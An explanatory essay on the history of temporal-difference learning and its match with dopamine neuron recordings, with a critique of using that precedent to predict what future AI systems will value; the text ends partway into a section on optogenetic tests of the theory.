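# Temporal-difference learning and dopamine as a precedent for brain-based theories of AI values

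## The precedent and the argument built on it

Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) is a method for teaching machines to predict reward. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, partly with animal learning in mind. In the mid-1990s, some neuroscientists who knew the method noticed that certain midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine fire in a pattern very close to the error signal that drives TD learning. Researchers later used two more ideas from machine learning to study the brain. In meta-reinforcement learning, training by reward produces a network that can learn new tasks with its weights fixed. In distributional reinforcement learning, the learner predicts the whole spread of possible future rewards, not only the average.

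Some AI safety researchers now use theories of how brains learn from reward, including this work, to predict what future AI systems will care about. The dopamine research supports this approach less clearly than it seems to, partly because of the vocabulary.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of how animals and machines learn what to do from good and bad outcomes, without instructions or worked examples. For example, nobody can explain to a dog how to get a biscuit. It barks, jumps up and sits, and sometimes a biscuit follows. After some weeks, it sits as soon as it hears the lid of the biscuit tin.

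*Reward* is the number a learner receives for an outcome, for example 1 for a biscuit, 0 for nothing and −1 for a scolding. The learner does not choose these numbers. A designer sets them in a computer program, and innate circuits make food rewarding to a dog. The *policy* is the rule by which the learner chooses its actions. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) writes it as a probability for each action in each situation. For example, when a new dog hears the biscuit tin, its policy might be to bark half the time and sit one time in ten. In current AI systems the policy is often a neural network.

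Reward often comes late, which makes it a poor guide by itself. Nobody can eat the sound of a lid. Many learners therefore also keep a *predicted value* for each situation, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from there. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ:

$V = \text{the average of } r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

Here $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a biscuit two steps away with a reward of 1 adds 0.81 to the predicted value of the present moment.

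The *reward prediction error* is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it predicted. If the dog expects one biscuit and gets three, the error is +2 and the prediction goes up. If it gets none, the error is −1. An error can also occur before any food appears, as when the dog is dozing and expects nothing, then hears the lid and its predicted value jumps. TD learning uses these errors too, because it corrects each prediction towards the reward just received plus the next prediction.

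Some systems have two parts. The *actor* holds the policy and chooses actions. The *critic* takes no actions and learns predicted values only to train the actor. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse.

A predicted value depends on how the learner will behave (its policy) as well as on the situation. Jensen shows this with a small grid on which a simulated learner gets +50 for reaching a goal, −100 for walking off a cliff and −1 for every other step. If the learner moves at random, the squares beside the cliff have low predicted values even when the goal is close, because it keeps falling off. If it follows the best route, every square on the same grid has a high predicted value.

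### Two meanings of "value"

Researchers usually call this quantity "value", which causes confusion when the discussion turns to values in the everyday sense. In the technical sense, "the dog has learned the value of sitting" means that sitting near the tin has a high predicted value, because biscuits tend to follow. In the everyday sense, it means that the dog cares about sitting, or about doing as it is told, and would sit even for a stranger who had no biscuits. The technical claim can be true while the everyday one is false. If the biscuits stop for good, the prediction falls each time the dog sits and gets nothing, and a dog that sat only for biscuits will stop sitting.

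People who worry about AI use *values* to mean what a person, animal or AI system cares about and pursues, including in situations unlike those it was trained in. A predicted value is instead a forecast of future reward, which can be wrong and goes out of date when the world or the policy changes.

Even the discount factor can cause this mix-up. Jensen gives three interpretations of it. The learner may care less about distant rewards; there may be a fixed chance at each step that the task ends, which makes distant rewards less likely to arrive; or discounting may only be a way to make learning less noisy. Jensen thinks the last fits practice best, since researchers generally score trained systems without discounting. On that interpretation, the discount factor is central to the definition of "value" but doesn't describe anyone's preferences.

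Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, proposes that "value" in humans "might mean almost exactly what it does in RL". In the boldest version of his idea, a person who values freedom has a learned critic that responds to her concept of freedom by triggering dopamine, much as a mouse's dopamine system responds to a light that comes before food. This may be right, but it is a hypothesis about brains, and using the same word for both meanings makes it sound like a definition.

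A reader of Herd's post objected that heroin would excite the reader's reward system enormously, yet the reader does not want it. Herd answered that the critic also attaches a very negative prediction to withdrawal and degradation, which makes the overall prediction negative. The reader thought the aversion was in the actor, as the product of a lifetime of training, while Herd thought it would show up in both the actor and the critic. Three things are distinct here: the reward heroin would deliver, which is high; the value that someone who has never used heroin predicts for seeking it out, which is probably low; and what that person cares about, such as health or a family. Herd and his reader disagree about how closely the last two coincide, and measuring the reward cannot settle that.

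### The success story

People who work between neuroscience and AI describe the dopamine story as a triumph. On a 2024 podcast from The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the host Paul Middlebrooks called TD learning and reward prediction "the big success story" of his area. One of his guests, Ali Mohebi, had just pointed out that work on dopamine began with Parkinson's disease and the control of movement.

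Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), of the AI company DeepMind, give a fuller account in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, which introduces a new *Nature* paper to a general audience. Its subtitle refers to "a fruitful relationship between neuroscience and AI". They begin with Pavlov's dogs, then turn to the late 1980s, when computer scientists wanted algorithms that could learn complex behaviour from rewards and punishments alone. Around the same time, neuroscientists were struggling to explain dopamine neurons, whose firing had some connection to reward but also depended on sensory input and changed as the animal gained experience. "Fortuitously", a few people knew both literatures and saw the match. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson write that thousands of experiments have since tested and validated the theory.

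They then present their own result. Distributional reinforcement learning had worked well in artificial networks, so they and a Harvard laboratory looked for it in recordings from mice and found dopamine cells that differed in how optimistic their predictions were. They argue that the finding raises new questions for neuroscience about impulsivity and depression, and that it "validates distributional reinforcement learning" for AI because the brain already uses the algorithm. They hope that brain research will feed back into AI and complete "the virtuous circle".

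The history is mostly sound, but "validates" claims too much. Programs using distributional methods had already been validated before anyone checked the mice, by outscoring standard ones on a set of 57 Atari games under the same training conditions. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson chart those scores themselves. If brains use a method too, that is some further reason to think well of it, but a weaker one than the scores. They also show only half of the circle between AI and neuroscience. In both of their examples an idea from computer science helps to explain the brain, and they offer influence in the other direction only as a hope. Readers could easily miss this. The Independent's *Artificial intelligence*, a news report on the same finding, told them that AI research typically borrows from neuroscience, although in this case neuroscience had borrowed from AI. Gershman (2024) examined such claims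 in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that the brain inspired AI researchers loosely and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

### From dopamine to the values of AI systems

The success story can carry more weight than its tellers put on it. Written out in steps, the argument from precedent goes like this:

1. Computer scientists built an algorithm for learning from reward, and it turned out to describe dopamine neurons.
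2. This was no fluke, since meta-reinforcement learning and distributional reinforcement learning later found counterparts in the brain as well.
3. So brains and artificial learners share principles, and a good account of one is a good guide to the other.
4. Human values grow out of reward learning in the brain.
5. Therefore an account of how that happens is a good basis for predicting which values AI systems will acquire.

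Steps 1 and 2 are historical, step 3 generalises from a handful of cases, and step 4 is a contested claim about people. The best-known theory that would supply the account in step 5 comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He traces all human motivation to reward signals and instincts that evolution built into the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Few who find such theories promising rely on the precedent alone. Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, cites the link between TD learning and dopamine as one reason the brain was a "North Star" for early deep learning, but grants that AI then developed separately. He supports Byrnes's theory with other evidence, such as a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where they would be expected if the brain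 has a set of elaborate innate teaching signals.

Herd relies more heavily on the experimental record. After reviewing the laboratory findings, he calls it "the obvious move" to suppose that all human decisions use the same computations. He acknowledges that most of the good data come from animals making short, easy predictions, such as that a food pellet will arrive exactly three seconds after a red light, and that nobody has direct data on how the critic would deal with abstract ideas. He labels the step from food pellets to ideas like freedom an extrapolation.

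A successful exchange between neuroscience and AI can bear on whether the brain uses a particular algorithm, whether copying the brain improves AI, or what an AI system will come to care about. A good answer to one of these questions may not help answer the others.

Nearly all the strong evidence concerns the brain's algorithm. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in the landmark monkey experiments of the 1990s behaved like a reward prediction error, and that other groups have since found such signals across tasks, species and recording methods. They rank the finding among the most replicated in neuroscience. They also list results that a reward error cannot easily explain, such as a role for dopamine in learning without reward, and they expect the field either to improve the TD account significantly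 or to abandon it. They present the history as a "template" for joining theory to experiment in neuroscience, which is a much more modest lesson than step 5.

Copying the brain has a mixed record of improving AI. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system was, in Marblestone's words, "in part a digital echo" of dopamine-based learning and of hippocampal replay, the brain's rehearsal of past experience. Marblestone says that by about 2020 many in AI had accepted Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple general methods with enormous computing power beat hand-crafted designs, including brain-inspired ones. Language models use the transformer, an architecture that draws little on the brain. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter, uses the transformer as its chief example of a powerful and "un-brain-like" machine.

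These two questions also cover nearly all of NeuroAI, the field that joins the disciplines. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* describes NeuroAI as two intertwined programmes, one that uses AI to model intelligent behaviour and one that uses neuroscience to improve AI. Researchers can pursue either programme without asking what a trained system will care about.

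Evidence on that last question would come from using a theory of reward learning to forecast what a trained system will pursue in circumstances unlike its training, and then checking the forecast. Neither dopamine recordings nor Atari scores test such a forecast. To draw conclusions about AI systems' values from the dopamine findings, one has to add at least two premises. One is that the AI system learns in roughly the way the brain does. Marblestone concedes that developers do not train language models this way, and that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model has little to say about AI safety. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

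The other premise is that knowing how a system learns tells you what it will end up caring about. Marblestone's own example makes this look doubtful. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception, although the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. He attributes the difference to innate teaching signals. So a researcher could have the learning rule exactly right and still not know whether an animal would learn to bury nuts or to deceive others.

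## From animal conditioning to temporal-difference learning, 1968 to 1990

TD learning extends an older theory of animal learning, which grew out of a puzzling finding about fear in rats. Psychologists had usually assumed that an animal will connect two events if one closely follows the other often enough, as when a dog learns to salivate at a bell that rings before food arrives. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University in Canada, showed that repetition was not enough. In his experiments a light repeatedly came on before a shock, but some of the rats learned almost nothing about the light.

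### Blocking

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin measured a hungry rat's fear by how much less it pressed a bar for food pellets. After the rats had learned to press the bar, a noise or a light came on for three minutes, four times in each two-hour session, and ended with an unavoidable half-second electric shock. As a rat came to expect the shock, it pressed the bar less while the signal was on. Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total for those three minutes and the three minutes before. A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal made no difference, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the signal.

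In the main experiment, one group of rats had 16 pairings of the noise with shock, then eight in which the noise and the light came on together before the shock. A comparison group had only the eight combined pairings. When Kamin then turned on the light alone, the comparison rats almost stopped pressing (a median ratio of 0.05). The rats trained first on the noise kept pressing nearly as usual (0.45), much like rats that had heard the noise before 24 shocks and had never seen the light (0.44). The first two groups had both seen the light before a shock eight times, but in the first group, earlier learning about the noise had *blocked* learning about the light.

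Blocking was robust. In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin drew on more than 1,000 rats and found that light blocked noise just as noise blocked light. Tripling the number of combined pairings to 24 left the ratio at 0.45. When rats had only four noise pairings beforehand, too few to learn fully about the noise, blocking was partial (0.26).

Kamin first guessed that rats never noticed the light because the noise held their attention, but his own data ruled this out, at least for the first combined trial. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 when the light was first added, before any shock had followed it, so the rats had noticed a change. They could also use the light when it signaled that no shock would come. When Kamin left out the shock on the combined trials, the ratio reached 0.31 by the second such trial, compared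 with 0.02 in rats that heard the noise alone without a shock.

Next he made the light informative by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light to the noise. The ratio for the light fell to 0.14, and blocking nearly disappeared. Rats that received 4 milliamps from the beginning still showed blocking (0.36), so the change in the shock mattered more than its strength.

To explain all these results, Kamin proposed that a shock teaches an animal something only if it is surprising. He tested this by giving rats a second, unexpected shock shortly after each combined trial, and these rats did learn about the light.

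Kamin acknowledged that his explanation based on surprise was circular. He inferred from the rats' behavior on the first combined trial that the trial had surprised them, then used surprise to explain that behavior. Avoiding this circularity would require a theory that specified in advance how surprising any given event should be.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published such a theory in 1972. They gave each cue (a light, a noise, a bell) an associative strength $V$, which can be read as how much of the outcome the cue predicts. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by the same rule:

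$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \eta\,(\lambda - \textstyle\sum_j V_j)$

Here $V_i$ is the strength of one cue, and $\sum_j V_j$ is the total strength of all the cues present on that trial. The symbol λ (lambda) is the size of the actual outcome. The learning rate η (eta), between 0 and 1, sets how much a single trial changes the strength. The bracketed term is the prediction error, which quantifies Kamin's "surprise".

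Blocking follows from using the summed strength of all the cues present as the prediction. If the shock has a λ of 1, the noise has a strength close to 1 after 16 pairings. The light is then added with a strength of 0, so the total prediction is still close to 1, the error is close to 0, and the light gains almost no strength. In the comparison group, both cues start at 0 and gain strength together. If a stronger shock with a λ of 2 is used when the light is added, the error is about 1 and the light gains strength, as it did in Kamin's rats.

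Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, rearrange the rule for a single cue so that the new prediction is a weighted average, with weight η on the latest outcome and 1 − η on the old prediction. The prediction is therefore a running average of past outcomes in which recent ones count most. If food follows a bell half the time, the prediction fluctuates around half a portion of food.

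The rule also correctly predicted effects that were previously unknown, including one that psychologists call overexpectation (Niv, 2009, *Reinforcement learning in the brain*). An animal learns about two cues separately, each followed by the same reward, and then meets both cues together, followed by just one such reward. After these combined trials it responds less to each cue, although it has had more rewards than animals that skipped them. The textbook chapter *Learning to predict* explains the effect with a barista who has two regular customers, each of whom always tips a dollar. When they walk in together, the barista expects two dollars, gets one, and expects less from each of them next time.

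Blocking alone would not have settled the matter because, as Daw and Tobler point out, it has other explanations. The main alternatives concerned attention, including the idea that animals learn to ignore a cue that adds no information. But after a blocking procedure, rabbits later learned about the blocked light as fast as untrained rabbits did, which is hard to explain if they had learned to ignore it.

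Niv describes two major shortcomings of the rule. One is that its smallest unit is a whole trial. It predicts the same learning whether the bell rings a second before the food, a minute before it or at the same moment, although animals learn very differently in these cases. Outside a laboratory, there is also no experimenter to decide where a trial begins and ends.

The other shortcoming of the Rescorla–Wagner rule is that it does not account for *second-order conditioning*. A dog learns that a bell means food. The experimenter then pairs a click with the bell, without food, and the dog begins to salivate at the click. Under the rule, the click's strength should instead drop below zero, because the error is negative on a trial with a click, a bell and no food. Niv's everyday example of second-order conditioning is money, which people work for because it leads to food and shelter.

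The rule also fails to explain why an animal that has heard a tone many times with no consequence is slower to learn when the tone later starts to predict something. During the early exposure, nothing was predicted and nothing happened, so the error was zero. Nor can the rule explain *backward blocking*, in which an animal learns about two cues together, then sees one of them rewarded alone, and afterwards responds less to the other. The rule changes only the cues that are present. TD learning in its simplest form fixed the two faults that Niv describes but still had these others.

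### From whole trials to moments: 1981 and 1983

Richard Sutton had studied psychology as an undergraduate, and Andrew Barto supervised his doctorate in computer science. They drew on both conditioning research and engineering. In a 1981 article in *Psychological Review*, they pointed out that the Rescorla–Wagner rule was nearly the same as one that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960 for training adaptive circuits. *Learning to predict* derives the Rescorla–Wagner rule by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce an error. Developers also use gradient descent to train neural networks.

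The 1981 article also presented a new model of conditioning that ran moment by moment. At each moment, the model adds up the predictions from all the cues present, plus the outcome itself if it is occurring, to give a single output. A rise in this output strengthens the cues that were present shortly before, and a fall weakens them. Each cue leaves a trace that fades with time, so recent cues change most. The model can explain how the dog learns about the click without any food. The bell raises the output because the dog already knows about the bell, and the click gains strength because its trace is still fresh.

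The model was flawed because it combined outcome and prediction in one total. When a shock ended, the output fell, and the fall weakened any cue whose trace had not yet faded. With some ordinary timings, a signal that reliably preceded a shock could therefore come to predict the absence of one.

Two years later, *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) moved from predicting events to controlling them. Its simulated learner had to balance a pole hinged to the top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a track. The learner's only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of the track.

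When the pole falls, it is hard to know which push caused it. The mistake may have come many pushes earlier, and the last few pushes may have been right. Barto and his co-authors solved this problem with two simple units, an actor that chose the pushes and a critic that learned how much trouble each position of the cart and pole usually led to.

For example, if failure counts as a reward of −1, every other moment counts as 0, and there is no discounting, the critic might predict a value of −0.2 for the current position. The actor pushes left, the pole tilts further, and the critic predicts −0.6 for the new position. The pole hasn't fallen and the reward is still 0, but the predicted value has dropped by 0.4. This drop immediately serves as an error signal for both parts. It makes the actor less likely to push left in the first position again, and it lowers the critic's prediction for that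 position.

### The temporal-difference rule

Sutton worked out the critic's learning rule in his doctoral research and gave the general theory in 1988. In its standard form the rule has two lines. The first gives the error:

$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$

The second corrects the prediction:

$V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \eta\,\delta$

The error is δ (delta), and $r$ is the reward that arrives at this step. $V(\text{now})$ is the predicted value of the present situation, and $V(\text{next})$ is the predicted value of the next one. As before, γ (gamma) is the discount factor and η is the learning rate.

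The rule works because correct predictions have to agree with each other. The total reward expected from the present situation is the reward that comes now plus the discounted total expected from the next situation. If the predictions are right, δ is zero on average. If δ tends to be positive, the prediction for the present situation is too low. The learner doesn't need to know how likely each next situation is, because it encounters them in the right proportions. If γ is 0, the next prediction drops out and TD learning reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

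Suppose that a light (situation $s_1$) comes on at an unpredictable time. A tone ($s_2$) follows it, then a reward of 1, and the trial ends. Let γ be 1, the learning rate 0.5 and all predictions 0 at the start. Because the light is unpredictable, the predicted value of the moment before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error when the light appears | Error when the tone follows | Error at the reward | $V(s_1)$ after the trial | $V(s_2)$ after the trial |
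|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

On the first trial the error is zero until the reward, which is completely unexpected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of this error is added to the prediction for the tone, which rises to 0.5. On the second trial the prediction for the light is still 0 when the tone appears, so δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the prediction for the light rises to 0.25. The learner already expects 0.5 when the reward arrives, so the error there is only 0.5. On the third trial the light produces a positive error for the first time, of 0.25.

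Over the four trials, the error at the reward shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while the error at the light grows from 0 to 0.5. With more training, both predictions approach 1. The reward then produces no error, and the light produces an error of 1. If the reward now fails to arrive, the learner gets 0 where it expected 1, so the error is −1 at the moment the reward was due.

The light's prediction rose on the second trial because of the tone's prediction, before the learner received that trial's reward. Researchers call it *bootstrapping* when a learner updates a prediction from a later prediction instead of from the final outcome. Early on, bootstrapping can spread mistakes, since a wrong prediction for the tone passes to the light. It can also be slow. A learner that waited for the end of each trial and then corrected both predictions towards the reward would have raised the light's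 prediction on the first trial.

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) argued that the trade is usually worth making. He gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare each day's forecast with the weather. With TD learning, if the forecast is a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the forecaster can use Tuesday's forecast right away to raise the forecast for days like Monday. TD learning needs less memory and less peak computation because the forecaster doesn't have to store a week of forecasts and correct them all at once.

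Temporal-difference learning can also make better use of experience. Imagine a player who reaches an unfamiliar position, moves to one that she knows loses nine times in ten, and then wins by luck. If she learns only from the result, she will rate the unfamiliar position highly. Learning from the next prediction would lead her to rate it poorly, and she would probably be right, because that prediction draws on all her earlier games.

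Sutton proved that the method converges on correct predictions, but only for special cases. He noted that others had used such methods before with little understanding of why they worked. His earliest example was Arthur Samuel's 1950s checkers program, which was not based on conditioning experiments.

### Back to the animals

After developing the general method, Sutton and Barto returned to conditioning. In May 1989 Sutton (1989) announced online that they had finished "a major new paper" relating the TD learning in their pole-balancer to classical conditioning in animals. It appeared in 1990 as a book chapter, *Time-Derivative Models of Pavlovian Reinforcement*.

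Their 1990 model kept Rescorla and Wagner's ideas that errors drive learning and that the predictions of all the cues present add up, but it replaced the old error with δ. Because δ includes the reward separately from the predictions, the end of a shock no longer counts as a change in prediction, which fixes the flaw in the 1981 model.

The model also explains why the dog responds to the click. No food comes when the bell follows the click, but the bell has a high predicted value, so δ is positive and the click's prediction rises. This rise should not last if food never follows. *Learning to predict* notes that in the model the prediction rises temporarily, then returns to zero or even becomes negative. In experiments, too, animals given many pairings stop responding to a cue like the click and come to treat it as a sign that no reward is coming.

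Because the TD model represents timing, it also makes a new prediction about blocking. Suppose an experimenter trains a rat on the noise until its prediction is 1, then adds a light that comes on before the noise. The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats the trial as a single event, so the noise should block the light as usual. Under the TD rule, the total prediction jumps when the noise arrives, and this positive error strengthens the light's prediction. When the shock comes, the two cues together predict too much, and both lose a little strength. Over many trials the light takes over the prediction and the noise loses its own, even though the noise alone already predicted the shock perfectly. E. James Kehoe and his colleagues had reported a reversal of this kind in rabbits in 1987.

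In a companion chapter in the same book, Barto et al. (1990) treated the TD model of conditioning as a computational method for solving engineering problems.

### From backgammon to Atari

The best-known early success of TD learning was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from a description of the board. After each roll of the dice, the program compared the positions it could reach and moved to the one with the highest estimate, so it needed no separate actor.

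TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. It received no reward until a game ended, but after each earlier move it adjusted its estimate for one position towards its estimate for the next, just as the light gained its value from the tone. Its play was close to random at first, but after very many games it was near the level of the strongest human players, some of whom changed how they played certain opening rolls after studying its choices. The dice helped by producing positions that the program would never have reached through its own choice of moves. Dudhabhate and Costa note that programmers also used TD learning to train chess programs to master level.

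A board game has exact rules, so a program can list its possible moves and see where each one leads. A learner often has no such list. In 1989 Christopher Watkins, a doctoral student at Cambridge, described a version of TD learning for this situation, called Q-learning. It stores a predicted value $Q$ for each *action* in each situation, and corrects it with the error

$\delta = r + \gamma \max Q(\text{next}) - Q(\text{now})$

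where $Q(\text{now})$ belongs to the action just taken, and $\max Q(\text{next})$ is the highest predicted value among the actions available in the next situation. The learner can then choose well by comparing the stored numbers, without knowing how the world works.

DeepMind's deep Q-network, presented in 2013 and extended in a 2015 *Nature* paper, combined this rule with a much larger neural network. The network received the pixels of an Atari video game and predicted a value for each position of the joystick and button. The reward was the change in score. DeepMind trained a new copy on each of several dozen games, using the same design and settings, and on many of them it played at or above the level of a professional games tester.

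Bootstrapping can make a neural network's predictions unstable. Correcting the prediction for one screen also shifts the predictions for similar screens, unlike in the example with the light and the tone, where each prediction can change separately. One of these is the next screen, whose prediction supplies the target, so each correction also moves the target. DeepMind's 2015 version took its targets from an older copy of the network, which it updated only occasionally. It also stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, so that consecutive, nearly identical screens did not dominate the learning.

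The score in *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at zero because the player has to climb down ladders, cross a floor and avoid a skull before earning any points, and a beginner pressing buttons more or less at random almost never gets that far. When every reward and every prediction is 0, the error is also 0.

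## Dopamine neurons as a prediction-error signal, 1990 to the present

While Sutton and Barto were developing TD learning, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz was recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. He began publishing the recordings in 1986, and theorists began presenting TD models of these neurons only around 1992. He could not have designed his early experiments to suit the theory, which makes the later match between the theory and his data more impressive.

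Dopamine neurons sit in two neighboring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibers spread widely, mainly to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps to select actions, and to the frontal cortex. People who lose many of these neurons develop the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) lists older findings that also tied dopamine to reward. Cocaine and amphetamine work partly by prolonging dopamine's effects. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways through an electrode, and often prefer this to food and sex. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. But none of these findings showed what the neurons do from moment to moment, which is the timescale of a TD error.

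### Three observations in monkeys

In an experiment published in 1990, Ranulfo Romo and Schultz had monkeys reach into a box they couldn't see inside. The monkeys touched a morsel of apple on the end of a wire, a bare wire, or nothing. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, report that over 80% of the recorded neurons fired a short burst when the monkey touched the food. They did not fire for the arm movement, the search of an empty box or the bare wire.

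Once a signal predicted the food, the neurons fired at the signal instead. In another version of the task, the door of the box sprang open as a cue to reach. After the monkeys had learned this, 77% of the neurons fired when the door opened and did not respond when the fingers touched the food. In 1992 Ljungberg, Apicella and Schultz reported the same change with a light that was the cue to press a lever for a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired at the juice, but after training they fired at the light, and the juice no longer had a significant effect.

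Firing also dropped when an expected reward did not come. In a 1993 experiment, monkeys still learning which of two levers to press sometimes chose the wrong one and got no juice. At the moment the juice would have arrived, firing fell below its background rate. No light or sound marked that moment, so the drop must have depended on some internal record of when the juice was due.

The TD error in the worked example with the light and the tone goes through the same three changes.

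The 1993 data also matched TD learning in a less obvious way. In some tasks, one light showed the monkey which lever to press and a second, the "go" light, signaled when to press it. When the "go" light came exactly one second after the first, the neurons did not respond to it. When the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, they did. Both lights predicted juice, so a cell that fired for any predictor of reward would have fired in both tasks. In TD learning, the predicted value jumps when the "go" light comes at an unpredictable time, because the juice is suddenly close, but not when the light comes after a fixed delay, because the learner already expects it.

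Dudhabhate and Costa apply their figure of 55 to 80% of neurons to all three observations. The 1997 article gives that range for neurons that responded to food, juice and similar stimuli, before it discusses the move to the cue and the dip. The 77% in the food-box experiment supports a similar share for the move to the cue. The early papers offer less evidence for the dip, which Montague and colleagues illustrate with a single neuron.

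The neurons' activity also differed from a pure reward-prediction error. They fired in response to new and surprising objects, usually only for the first few presentations, and they rarely responded to signals of something unpleasant, such as a puff of air to the hand.

### The 1996 and 1997 models

Montague and colleagues set out to show how a real brain could compute a TD error. In their model, each light or sound activates a group of cells in the cortex, and each group has an adjustable connection to a single unit, P, which stands for a small number of dopamine neurons. The strengths of the active connections add up to a predicted value $V$. P receives only the change in $V$ from one moment to the next, and a separate input tells it about reward $r$:

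$\delta(t) = r(t) + V(t) - V(t-1)$

This is the TD error without discounting. Since a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, P has a background rate that stands for an error of zero, and it fires faster or slower than this for positive and negative errors. P then sends the error to all its targets, where it changes each connection $w_i$ according to how active that input was a moment earlier:

$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\, x_i(t-1)\,\delta(t)$

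Here $x_i$ is the activity of input $i$ and η is the learning rate. A connection whose input was silent has $x_i = 0$ and does not change, so a single signal broadcast across the brain can still correct the right predictions. This fits the anatomy of dopamine neurons, which collect input from many regions and send the same output to very many targets.

The model has to explain how a single flash of light can predict juice a second later rather than immediately. It assumes that the flash sets off a series of internal signals, one for each later time step, each with its own connection. This is a large assumption, and in 1997 Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that "virtually nothing" was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods.

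The 1996 model used recordings that Schultz's group had already published, so reproducing them did not test the model. Its new predictions were about how people choose between cards in a simple decision task. Schultz and colleagues later reported that the model matched human choices well in such tasks.

Schultz and two of the theorists, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, published an article in *Science* in 1997. It used the general TD rule, with a discount factor, to simulate how the error signal changes during training. In each trial, a cue appears at time step 10, another at step 20 and a reward at step 60. On the first trial, the only error occurs at the reward. Over many trials, the error moves to the cue at step 10, because nothing predicts that cue. If the reward is missing on a trial partway through training, the error turns sharply negative at step 60.

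The article made two predictions for new experiments. When several signals lead up to a reward, the burst should move to the earliest reliable one as the animal learns. If a trained animal sees the first light but the second does not follow, firing should dip when the second light was due. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot make either prediction because it does not represent time within a trial.

Another result posed a problem that the article did not discuss. The neurons fired when Schultz's group delivered the juice half a second early or late, but their firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late. Schultz and colleagues write that the model accounts for the effects of changing the reward's timing. But the equations as they stand imply a dip after early juice too, because the light still predicts juice at the usual moment. Later modelers avoided this dip by having the arrival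 of a reward cancel the rest of the prediction. This was a reasonable repair, but matching the data required assumptions about timing that are not part of the TD rule.

Schultz's review *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a stricter test of the TD model, in which monkeys performed a task with several steps. The chance of reward rose towards the end of the sequence, so the discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle. The monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the difference between this sum and the earlier prediction. The review calls this the most complete match with the TD model reported up to then.

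### An actor and a critic in the basal ganglia

In the 1997 article, the error signal can also guide behavior, as it did in the pole-balancing program the article cites. A rat in a maze can learn to repeat actions that raise dopamine and avoid those that lower it, without first reaching a dead end.

Barto had already suggested where in the brain the actor and the critic might be. He wrote a chapter on critics in the brain for a 1995 book on the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, and another with James Houk and James Adams. In the joint proposal, patches of cells scattered through the striatum learn to predict reward and serve as the critic, and the tissue around them serves as the actor. Dopamine neurons compute the error and send it to both. Schultz also wrote a chapter for the book.

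Researchers have since revised the proposed locations of the actor and critic, often putting the critic in the lower (ventral) striatum and the actor in the upper (dorsal) striatum, and some now argue that dopamine can train actions without any predicted value. Evidence has also challenged the 1995 proposal's assumption that a single system controls the responses to the cue and the reward, which implies that the first should grow as the second shrinks. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice*, found that in the ventral striatum the response to a predicted reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the odor that predicted it took weeks to grow. Simple TD models do not easily explain this difference in timing.

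### Making the error artificially

Recordings show that dopamine resembles a prediction error, but they don't show that animals learn from it. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether they do with Kamin's blocking procedure. They used optogenetics, a technique that genetically alters chosen neurons so that light makes them fire.

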